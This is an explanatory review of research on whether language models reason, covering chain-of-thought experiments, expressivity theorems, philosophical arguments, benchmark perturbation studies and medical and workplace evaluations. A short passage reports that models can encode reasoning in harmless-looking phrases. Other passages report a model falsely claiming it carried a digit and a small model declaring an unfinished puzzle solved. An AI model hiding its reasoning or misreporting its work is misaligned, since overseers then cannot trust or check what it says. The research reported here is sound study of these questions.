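In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues tested whether a model that improves after training on worked solutions has learned what the steps mean. They trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, a task in which a program can check every step. Some models trained only on mazes and their solutions. Others also trained on records of how A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes, searched each maze.

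For each square it considers, A* records the distance travelled from the start and an estimate of the distance left to the goal, and it explores the squares with the lowest total first. The estimate ignores walls, so from a start at (2,10) to a goal at (8,3) it might be 6 + 7 = 13 squares. A typical line of the record gives a square's coordinates and these two numbers. One of the training sets contained 50,000 mazes with such records in plain English.

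Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, summarizes a finding that models improved on certain tasks even after training on semantically invalid traces, whose steps were corrupted or irrelevant. Improvement after training on reasoning traces is therefore not enough to show that a model follows the reasoning in them. Li, Cao and colleagues similarly found, in work on large models, that student models improved even when they trained on wrong solutions.

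But the maze models learned a narrow task from steps that the researchers had chosen. DeepSeek-R1-Zero found its own steps because they tended to lead to correct answers, so its steps could be more closely connected to its results. Training a model on bad steps also doesn't show whether the finished model relies on its chain of thought. Testing that requires altering the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. In an experiment Young describes, Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this with Claude models by cutting chains short and inserting mistakes. How much the answers depended on the chain varied substantially from task to task.

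The maze result also doesn't explain why meaningless steps would help. They might teach the model something incidental, such as the form of a coordinate, or they might help because each extra token gives the model more computation before it has to answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) discusses an experiment that supports the second possibility. Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that a model did equally well on a task with written reasoning or with meaningless filler tokens, but couldn't do the task when it had neither.

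### Why some problems need written steps

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, and each token passes through them once. A model that answers immediately can therefore perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however hard the question is. If it writes other tokens first, each one becomes input to the first layer, so the next pass can build on the result of the previous one.

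Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE and someone swaps the first and second, then the second and fifth, then the first and third. A person could write down the order after each swap: BACDE, BECDA, CEBDA. Each order is one swap away from the one before it, so someone who writes them all down can follow any number of swaps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can solve the mathematical version of this puzzle using a number of written steps proportional to the number of swaps. Mathematicians widely believe, but haven't proved, that a network of fixed depth can't solve it for every number of swaps without written steps.

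In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a model's power grows with the number of steps. The table summarizes this for a problem described in n tokens. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) restates the third row, and the last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

| Written steps allowed | What a transformer can solve |
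|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, about log n |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

The circuits in the first row can get wider as the problem gets longer, but not deeper. They can do many operations in parallel, such as counting votes, but probably can't carry out a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. Proofs for the lower rows typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer and use the written tokens to keep track of the computer's memory.

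These theorems concern what a network could do with the right parameters, which training may not find. They also have little bearing on problems of ordinary length. A network could combine the swaps in neighbouring pairs, reducing 1,024 swaps to 512, then 256, and finally to a single rearrangement after 10 rounds. A model with a hundred layers might be able to do that without writing anything. So the theory doesn't prove that any particular answer needed its chain of thought. But when a model solves long problems step by step and fails without the steps, the theory makes it very unlikely that the chain contributes nothing to the answer.

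Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can't replace written steps on every problem. They give the network more places to calculate in parallel, but because every dot is the same token, the dots can't carry a result back to the first layer. When a problem requires a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, the tokens have to carry information from one step to the next.

The written tokens needn't carry the reasoning in words that a reader would understand. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and a model could in principle use 120 harmless phrases as a code for them. Roger and Greenblatt, whose work Young cites, showed that models can encode reasoning in this way. The theory therefore supports the view that answers to hard problems depend on the written tokens, but it doesn't show that the words mean what they appear to mean.

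### Searle's room and Block's table

Long before language models could solve problems, philosophers argued about whether a convincing imitation of thought is thought. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and copies out other characters as answers, which could have come from a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese, and he concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

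The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply think this answer assumes what it is supposed to prove, because a system the man has memorized could understand things he doesn't.

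Searle also points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and asks why a simulation of understanding should be any different. One answer is that simulating a calculation also performs it. If a program simulates a clerk adding 36 and 59 and the simulated clerk gets 95, the program has done the sum, and anyone can use the result. Some activities consist of deriving information from other information, so carrying out the same steps in another medium is doing the activity. If reasoning is one of these, simulated reasoning is reasoning. Searle could accept this for arithmetic and still deny that the program understands what a number is. But his argument is about understanding, and a room that answered hard new questions correctly would still show human-level reasoning, regardless of what, if anything, understood the questions.

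Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is a stronger challenge to judging intelligence by behaviour. Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It could pass the Turing test, but Block holds that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote the conversations. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it.

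No one could build such a table. If a judge sends only 10 messages and each could be any of 1,000 sensible ones, the table needs replies for 10³⁰ conversations. That is 10¹⁸ times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Language models therefore have to generalize, although a particular answer could still come from memory.

Block's point about internal processes still holds, and it makes the tracing experiments relevant. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a small memorized table for one-digit sums, but it combined the result with a separate estimate rather than looking up 36 + 59 as a whole. It also used the same table entry to predict the year of a journal. On Block's view, the model's false claim that it carried the 1 would count against its knowledge of itself, but not necessarily against the intelligence of its arithmetic.

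### Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning

Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity", and argue that it can be purely behavioural. People often learn to reason by copying others, and use shortcuts without grasping why they work. A model that imitates someone thinking aloud, tests what it has written and corrects it can also reach conclusions that nobody gave it. They accept that such a model lacks the understanding and common sense that would make its reasoning robust. They think the comparison of language models to parrots, which Bender and colleagues made popular in 2021, no longer fits, because a parrot doesn't learn from its own utterances.

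They also consider a stronger view, in which the written steps describe a matching reasoning process inside the network. They see little reason to believe this of current models, and the addition case is a clear counterexample. Their own view doesn't require the words to describe an inner process, so unmentioned hints are weaker evidence against it.

Kempt and Lavie's view requires the written steps to contribute to the answer. If a model settled on its answer first and the steps made no difference, it would have imitated reasoning without using it to solve the problem, like an actor who recites a grandmaster's analysis while someone else chooses the moves. The experiments that replace or damage chains of thought are therefore the most important evidence on this view. Their mixed results suggest that it is right about some answers and wrong about others, even for the same model.

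Højer takes reasoning to mean thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues that language models don't do it. He describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the current context and returns a probability for each possible next token. Its training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a rule of logic whenever the rule applies, so Højer would replace "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of a prediction from data.

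He proposes two ways to measure how closely a model approximates logic. The first is the probability the model assigns to a conclusion that follows from the preceding text. Given "Every mug in this shop is blue, and this mug is from this shop, so it is", a perfectly logical model would put all its probability on "blue". A model that gives it 97 percent falls short by 3 points. The second is how much the prediction changes when the wording changes but the logic stays the same. If replacing "mug" with "teapot" lowers the probability of "blue" to 90 percent, an irrelevant detail has affected the prediction.

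These are useful measurements, but the argument from Markov kernels is too broad. A program that checks proofs without ever making a mistake can also be described as a Markov process, because it takes its current state and returns the next one. What matters is which function the model computes. Højer's point about training is stronger for next-token prediction than for training on checked answers, which rewards correct conclusions directly but doesn't guarantee consistency either.

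The tracing experiments also count against the idea that "reasoning" is only a feature of the output's format. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it wrote only "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas active at an intermediate step, and when they swapped these for features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model had also learned a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, but changing the unwritten middle step still changed the answer as the logic of the question requires.

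If reasoning requires complete consistency, people don't reason either. Højer himself cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments showed that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. A standard that people can meet has to allow some inconsistency, so the disagreement becomes how much inconsistency a model shows and on which problems.

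## Telling reasoning from familiarity with similar text

A model that answers a well-known problem correctly may have worked out the answer or recalled it from similar text. To find out which, a tester can change the problem so that remembered text no longer helps while the reasoning stays the same, and then compare the scores. Suppose a kettle and a mug now cost £31 together, and the kettle costs £24 more than the mug, so the mug costs £3.50. A model that has only memorised the old answer of £1.50 will get this wrong, while a model with a general method should do about as well as before.

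It's difficult to make a problem less familiar without also changing how hard it is. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an unusual rule takes effort to keep in mind. A lower score on the altered problem is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, ideally with people who have tried both versions.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) started with 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics that models may have seen in training. They turned each question into a template and filled it with 50 different sets of names and numbers, keeping the numbers about as large as in the original test. They also made some versions with two extra conditions, and others with a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 4 of the 25 models.

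| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers generally lowered scores more than changing the names did. The smaller models lost 6 to 8 points when both changed, as we would expect if they had seen some of the original questions. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, so even in 2024 this kind of alteration was no great obstacle to a strong model.

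The extra conditions make a question take more reasoning than the original, so a lower score is weak evidence that a model relied on memory. In one question, for example, the added conditions make a phone call cheaper after 25 minutes and give a discount on a bill over $10.

Irrelevant details caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. School problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so a model that has learned from them may use every number in a question.

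Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as support for their hypothesis that the models matched patterns and couldn't reason logically. But they didn't give the altered questions to people, and pupils have also learned that the numbers in a question usually matter. Some of the questions were also unclear. One was how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether the donated food counts.

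### When a lower score is more than chance

The original scores in the table come from only 100 questions, so luck could account for a few points. A model that gets 93 percent of such questions right in the long run will score 96 or more on a set of 100 about one time in six, so o1-preview's fall from 96.0 to 92.7 is weak evidence by itself.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the falls in score were statistically significant for most models. Their test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, and Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that it should be treated as a sample too. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under those assumptions.

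Pairing each original problem with its altered version gives a more sensitive test. Suppose a model solves 92 percent of 200 problems in their original form and 80 percent in their altered form:

| | Altered version solved | Altered version failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Original solved** | 154 | 30 |
| **Original failed** | 6 | 10 |

The model solved only the original in 30 pairs and only the altered version in 6. The other 164 pairs had the same result in both versions, so they don't show which version is harder for the model. If the change made no difference, each of the 36 pairs with different results would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test then gives a probability of about 7 in 100,000 for a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6, in either direction, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

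The test shows that the change mattered, but not why. If people's scores fall from 85 to 75 percent on the same problems and the model's score falls 12 points, most of the model's drop may come from added difficulty.

Even this comparison depends on how we measure the fall. The model's error rate rose from 8 to 20 percent, a factor of 2.5, while the people's rose from 15 to 25 percent, a factor of less than 2. By that measure, the change hurt the model considerably more. A tester can avoid some of this ambiguity by comparing the model with people who scored about the same on the original problems.

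### Unusual rules and improbable answers

A tester can also keep the numbers and change the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave models familiar tasks with unfamiliar assumptions, such as addition in base nine. In base ten, 36 + 47 = 83. In base nine, 6 + 7 makes one nine, which is carried, and four left over, so the answer is 84. The method of adding and carrying is the same, but nearly all the sums in the training text use base ten.

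The models usually did better than chance under the unfamiliar rules but much worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule, which helps to distinguish misunderstanding the rule from failing to apply it. Most people would be slower and less accurate in base nine too, so a model could have a general method and still do somewhat worse under unfamiliar rules.

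In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) kept the rule for each task the same and varied how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages that were probable sentences and only 13 percent of those that were improbable.

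A model trained on next-token prediction could produce this effect by weighing possible messages the same way it weighs possible speakers. Suppose it decodes a message imperfectly, and the letters favour "a mug of tar" over "a mug of tea" by 20 to 1. If "tea" is 100 times as common as "tar" in that position, the combined evidence favours "tea" by 5 to 1. That guess would be reasonable for someone reading bad handwriting, but it is a mistake in a cipher, where the letters alone determine the message.

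A 2024 follow-up by the same group tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It still did better, and wrote fewer reasoning tokens, when the task or answer was probable, so training to reason had reduced the influence of familiar text but not removed it.

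People's reasoning depends on content as well. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a vowel always has an even number behind it. Testing the rule requires turning over the vowels and the odd numbers, but most people turn over the vowels and the even numbers. They do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, although the logic is the same. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compared people and language models on this puzzle and two other kinds of logical task. Both tended to reason better when the logic agreed with what they already believed. So doing worse on an unfamiliar version doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a person.

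### Explaining a concept and using it

Exams rely on questions that are hard to answer without understanding the subject. Someone who can define a haiku can probably recognise one, so a teacher may not need to ask for both. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that testing models this way works only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. When a model gets a concept wrong after correctly answering questions that no person could answer without understanding it, they call the mistake a "potemkin", after the fake villages of legend.

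Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to recognise examples of it, produce examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

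The failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The researchers doubled the error rate for recognising examples so that random guessing would score 1. The models gave the wrong answer on that task a little over a quarter of the time.

The researchers also asked each model to judge its own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 2 percent. But R1 was no better than most of the other models at using the concepts, so a model can give consistent answers and still use concepts incorrectly.

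The claim that no person would fail in this way needs more support. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but their main results include no scores from people. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a sunk cost and still miss one in a story. The researchers acknowledge a similar worry about the quadratic formula. They also tested models that had recognised several examples correctly as well as defining the concept, and these did only modestly better on further examples.

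*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar comparison for questions about what people believe and feel:

gap = accuracy on naming a mental state − accuracy on using it

Suppose Ana's brother moves the tea from the blue tin to the red one while she is out. We can test whether a model infers Ana's belief by asking where she thinks the tea is, and whether it can use that belief by asking which tin she will open. A model that gets 95 percent of the belief questions and 80 percent of the action questions right has a gap of 15 points. Using a belief also takes common sense and knowledge of causes, so a gap could come from a lack of either. A gap of zero could mean that the model is equally bad at both kinds of question, which is why the paper also reports the two accuracies.

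### Five uses of one rule

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the same idea to newer models and to rules the models had to discover. They used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They also asked each model to write a program for the rule, judge five possible examples, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

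A model got credit for a puzzle only if it passed all five of these tests on it. The table gives the percentage of puzzles credited to three of the five models.

| Model | Ordinary ARC answer correct | All five other tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 |

Kimi had the lowest ordinary score of any model but did about as well as Claude on the five tests together. A ranking by ordinary score alone would not have shown this.

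Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests on the same puzzle. A model that passed each test 90 percent of the time, independently, would pass all five on only 59 percent of the puzzles (0.9⁵). The real models did better than this calculation predicts from their separate scores, because some puzzles are either easy or hard in every form.

Beger and colleagues also compared five different tests of a rule with five repetitions of one test, using 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed in full. The five different tests exposed a failure 25.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.2 percent for the repeated test. Varying the tests therefore revealed some extra weaknesses, but most of the failures in this experiment would probably have appeared if the researchers had just asked the same kind of question again. This looks more like unreliability than a superficial understanding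 of the rule.

The researchers' strongest claim is that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the program agreed with that answer only 21 percent of the time. But a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so the low figure is mostly unavoidable. The figure does rule out that the model was consistently applying a different rule. Each test also took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't consult the program it had written, and reasoning effort was usually set low.

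At least some of the models had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so Beger and colleagues made 50 new ones. No model passed all five tests on more than 8 percent of the new puzzles. The drop from the public puzzles could mean that familiarity had helped there, but the new puzzles are also probably harder. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could give the ordinary answer, and nobody measured how often people would pass all five tests.

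### The collapse on four puzzles

The most public dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, and used a program to check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
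| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds fell to zero accuracy on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy reached zero, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were usually well below their output limit. Giving a model the complete procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help, so finding a method wasn't the only difficulty.

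A reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the experiment had measured the wrong things. It objected mainly that the models ran out of space to write the moves, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could solve a large Tower of Hanoi if allowed to write a program that produced the moves.

The first objection is right about the largest towers. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 disks from their revised paper. Their prompt also told models to write out every complete solution they considered, so a model that considered several for a 10-disk tower could use most of its token limit. But 8 disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the models still failed, typically after about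 40 moves.

Critics also suggested that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time will finish a 31-move solution in 73 percent of attempts, but a 255-move solution in only 8 percent. Shojaee and colleagues replied that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at a temperature of zero. That answers only part of the objection, because a model at zero temperature can still choose a wrong move. The timing of the errors is better evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which we wouldn't expect if the error rate were constant.

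The second objection is correct. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, so the original paper counted some impossible puzzles as failures. The revised version includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It also notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and three pairs can cross.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the two most disputed puzzles. Models still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when they worked through it a few moves at a time, so output length wasn't the only problem. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

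The second result is less impressive than it sounds. A puzzle of that size can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people, and then the solution is easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. Every actor is always with their own agent. The smaller puzzle, with three pairs and a boat for two, takes more thought because it has no such pattern.

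Familiarity may partly explain why Claude did better on some puzzles than others. Claude solved the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs are rare on the web. But Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for choosing each move, while River Crossing requires looking ahead. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving models the same crossing in its traditional form, with jealous husbands and their wives in place of agents and actors. If familiarity matters, models should score higher on this version.

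The third objection is that listing hundreds of Tower of Hanoi moves by hand mainly tests whether someone can follow the method without a slip. The experiment didn't include people, but many who know the method well would lose their place before move 255. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses a program to a student who uses software in an integration exam meant to test understanding of the method. But a person who writes a correct program for Tower of Hanoi does understand the method, unless they copied the program from a textbook.

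Qwen3-4B's attempt at the 7-disk Tower of Hanoi in *BeyondBench* (2025) is a clearer case of text that only resembles a solution. The small model was correct up to move 22 and then placed disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. It continued with illegal moves until move 63, where it wrote that all the disks had reached the right peg. The puzzle takes at least 127 moves with 7 disks and 63 with 6.

The Apple experiment tested models from early 2025, so its collapse points are weak evidence of where the newest systems would fail. It is still useful for showing how a model can have a method available and fail to carry it out.

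### One model, two scores

The same model can also score differently on the same test under different conditions. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles, consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. To play, a model needs a harness, the software that connects it to the games. A model might score 60 percent with a standard harness and 95 percent with one that its developer designed to manage the model's context.

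Training can't explain the 35-point difference, because the model is the same. Managing the context affects what information the model has when it chooses a move. A person playing a long game can remember what happened earlier or make notes, so a harness that helps a model do this may make the comparison with people fairer. But if a harness supplied hints about the games, some of the credit would belong to its designers.

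The 60 percent figure is better for comparing this model with others that used the standard harness, while the 95 percent figure is better evidence of what the whole system can do when its developer has adapted the software to the model.

### Ability that the answers don't show

Researchers sometimes look for an ability inside the network using a probe, a small program trained to read a particular kind of information from a model's activations. If the probe finds the right answer there while the model gives a wrong one, the model may have information that it doesn't use.

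*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig et al., 2026) compares probes with ordinary prompts on two tasks. The first is to find stories that share a moral, such as "slow and steady wins the race", but have different characters and settings. The second is to find phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons. In both tasks, the probe or the model has to rank the true matches above other candidates.

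The score, called mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1. At each true match, it takes the share of candidates up to that point that are correct, then averages these shares. If two true matches come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75.

| Method | Stories | Sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of a small Llama model | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Prompting the small Llama model | 0.35 | 0.18 |
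| Prompting GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The probe did about five times as well as the prompted model on the sermons. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small model had encoded the structure of the phrases but couldn't use it when prompted.

Another of their results makes this doubtful. Parallel phrases tend to be close together in a sermon, and a program that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The probe's activations came from the model reading the whole sermon, so they could reveal that distance. The prompted model received the candidates in random order with only a little of the surrounding text, so that position wouldn't help. The probe may therefore have succeeded by using a clue that the prompted model didn't have.

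The probe was also trained on labelled examples, so some of the skill could come from the probe itself. And a model doesn't necessarily use the information in its activations to write its answer.

Researchers could test for hidden ability more directly by choosing candidates equally far from the original phrase. If the probe still did well, they could add a few solved examples to the prompt, or strengthen the relevant direction in the activations, and see whether the model's own answers improved.

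## Playing a professional and doing the professional's work

A model that can solve new problems may still be unable to do a job, because most jobs involve more than solving assigned problems. An engineer also has to find out what the client needs, notice when a measurement looks wrong, and correct mistakes in the design.

### What a perfect player would still lack

Suppose a model could play any character so well that its words in every conversation were as good as those of the best person in that role. For some roles, this would be enough to do the professional's work. If the model plays a mathematician and correctly works out that x = 7, it has solved the equation, just as the improvising actor's chess moves are real moves.

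Research and engineering require more than saying what a professional would say. A model that played the role perfectly could say what an excellent engineer would say about a crack in a bridge, but someone still has to measure the crack again next month and change the advice if it has grown. This work requires reliability over many small decisions, fresh information, and correcting earlier mistakes. A capable model with the right tools and enough time might manage all of this, but we need experiments to find out whether it does.

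A judge also needs standing. A law student might write a better judgment than the judge, but it would have no legal force. The judge's ruling takes effect because the state appointed her, and a physician can prescribe drugs because she has a licence. The licence also gives her duties to her patients, who can complain or sue if she neglects them. A model can't gain standing by writing better, because other people have to confer it. Standing isn't enough on its own, though. A careless judge's ruling binds people until a higher court overturns it, but she isn't doing the work to the expected standard.

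| Role | What it needs besides the right words | Where that could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Solving an equation | Nothing | |
| Research, engineering | Reliability, fresh information, correction over time | A capable system with tools and time |
| Judge, physician | All of that, plus authority, duties and liability | Other people and their institutions |

Many jobs combine several kinds of work. A physician interprets a blood test, follows a patient's illness for years, and signs prescriptions. She can also adopt a model's diagnosis, but then she has to decide how carefully to check it, and she has to answer for it.

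### Diagnosing a written case and interviewing a patient

Medical tests often use vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient in which the writer has already chosen the relevant facts. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models do as well as or better than clinicians on such cases. It also cites an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2025) in which diagnostic accuracy was over 90 percent when models read the vignettes directly, but fell to about a third when members of the public used the models. Breda and colleagues attribute most of the drop to users omitting or misrepresenting information.

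Getting that information is part of a doctor's job. A patient with chest pain may not mention that it spreads to his arm because he doesn't know that this matters, so a doctor would ask. Breda and colleagues cite estimates that the conversation with the patient is the basis for 75 to 80 percent of diagnoses.

The Google researchers tested whether a model could lead this conversation. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots, assigned at random. One chatbot let the user guide the conversation. The others gathered more information, using either standard medical questions or questions the model chose. A diagnosis counted as correct if it was among the chatbot's five suggestions.

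The four interviewing chatbots were about 28 percent more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. Those that used standard questions were right 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.1 percent for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbots differed only in their instructions, so a model may have enough medical knowledge to make a diagnosis and still miss it because it didn't gather enough information from the user.

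For 517 of the conversations, two doctors also read the transcript and each listed possible diagnoses. Another doctor ranked their lists and the chatbot's without knowing who had written each one, and put the chatbot's first in more than half the cases. The chatbot's lists also contained the correct diagnosis more often. This is good evidence that the model could interpret a conversation at least as well as doctors could. It is weaker evidence about how the model compares with doctors at work, because these doctors couldn't ask their own questions, examine the patient or order a test. Also, the diagnosis counted as correct was whatever the participant reported hearing from a healthcare provider. However, the chatbots used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

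A model can also have a better manner than a clinician but less clinical skill. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. In subjective ratings, the best models scored 2.16 for expressed empathy and the experts 1.22. The best models also scored higher for the rigour of their diagnoses and the appropriateness of their treatments. But on objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by 27 percentage points on average, and the experts beat it by 37. The experts were also rated higher for professional interviewing, which reflected how efficiently they gathered information.

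Averages can hide rare, dangerous mistakes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 vignettes written by clinicians, each under 16 different sets of circumstances. The chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 percent of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

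A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the format of the test contributed to these failures. If so, the 52 percent is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot fails real patients, but its advice also depends on how someone describes an emergency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found a similar weakness in three newer models. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers to questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases.

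### Two tests of paid work

Two studies from October 2025 measured how often AI systems could match professionals at paid computer work, and their results were very different. *GDPval*, by OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), used tasks collected from people with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupations. *Remote Labor Index*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), used whole projects, mostly ones that freelancers had completed for clients.

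| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks from 44 occupations, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides | Projects such as animation, architecture and game development |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation, who compared unlabelled pieces of work | Trained evaluators, who compared the AI's work with the freelancer's |
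| Standard | As good as the professional's work, or better | As good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 took both tests, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. The standards don't explain much of it either, since both tests compared the AI's work with a professional's.

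The type of work explains more, because many projects in the Remote Labor Index involved video, 3D models or drawings, and the systems had difficulty checking what they had made. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the submissions, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The few successes included reports, sound editing, logos and data visualisations written in code.

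The size of the projects probably matters too. Suppose a project consists of five tasks, each as hard as those in GDPval, and the client rejects it if any part is inadequate. A system with an independent 47.6 percent chance of succeeding at each task would complete the whole project 2.4 percent of the time (0.476⁵). The close match with 2.5 percent is a coincidence, since the real projects weren't built this way, but the example shows that the two results needn't contradict each other.

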